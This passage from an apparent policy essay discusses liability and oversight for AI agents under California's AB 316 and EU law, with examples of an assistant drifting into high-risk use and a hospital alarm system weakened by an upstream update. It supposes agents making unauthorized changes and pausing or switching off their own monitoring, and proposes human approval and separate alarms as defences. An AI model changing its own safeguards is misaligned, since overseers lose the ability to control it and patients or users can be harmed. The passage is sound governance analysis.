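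If an agent's unauthorized change led to an injury, arguing that nobody told the agent to make it would do little to protect the company. AB 316 rules out that defence in California. According to the recitals to the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

Article 25 of the AI Act is less well suited to agents. Schnurr describes an assistant that works across a company's systems and begins to contribute to a high-risk task, although no one deployed it for that purpose. The rule on changed purposes fits cases where a person decides to use a system differently, but here nobody made that decision. Regulators are paying attention to how developers handle such problems, and by late November 2026 the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents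 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

A protection can also weaken without a person or an agent changing it. In another of Schnurr's examples, one AI system estimates surgical patients' risk, and a second uses that estimate to set alarms on the ward. Patients with a low estimated risk get looser alarm thresholds, so that nurses hear fewer false alarms. The first system's vendor then updates it to be more accurate for elderly patients. If the update moves some patients into a lower risk category, their alarms will go off later, even though the alarm system's vendor has changed nothing. The first vendor knows about the update, and the hospital knows which systems are connected, so each has information the other needs. The vendor should announce the change in advance, and the hospital should test the alarms again before accepting it.

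The best remedy for agents is to prevent them from changing their own protections. If an agent needs monitoring paused, it can ask a person, who can approve the request from an account the agent cannot use, on a screen that shows that monitoring will be paused and for how long. An instruction such as "Fix the failing job" would then never be enough to authorize the pause. A separate alarm should also sound whenever monitoring stops, in case an agent finds another way to turn it off.

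The company also has to decide who may give that approval. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models has developers allocate four responsibilities for the most serious risks: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). An engineer whose work the monitoring slows down should not be able to approve a pause alone. The manager who owns the risk should decide, and someone outside that manager's team should check afterwards that the monitoring has resumed.
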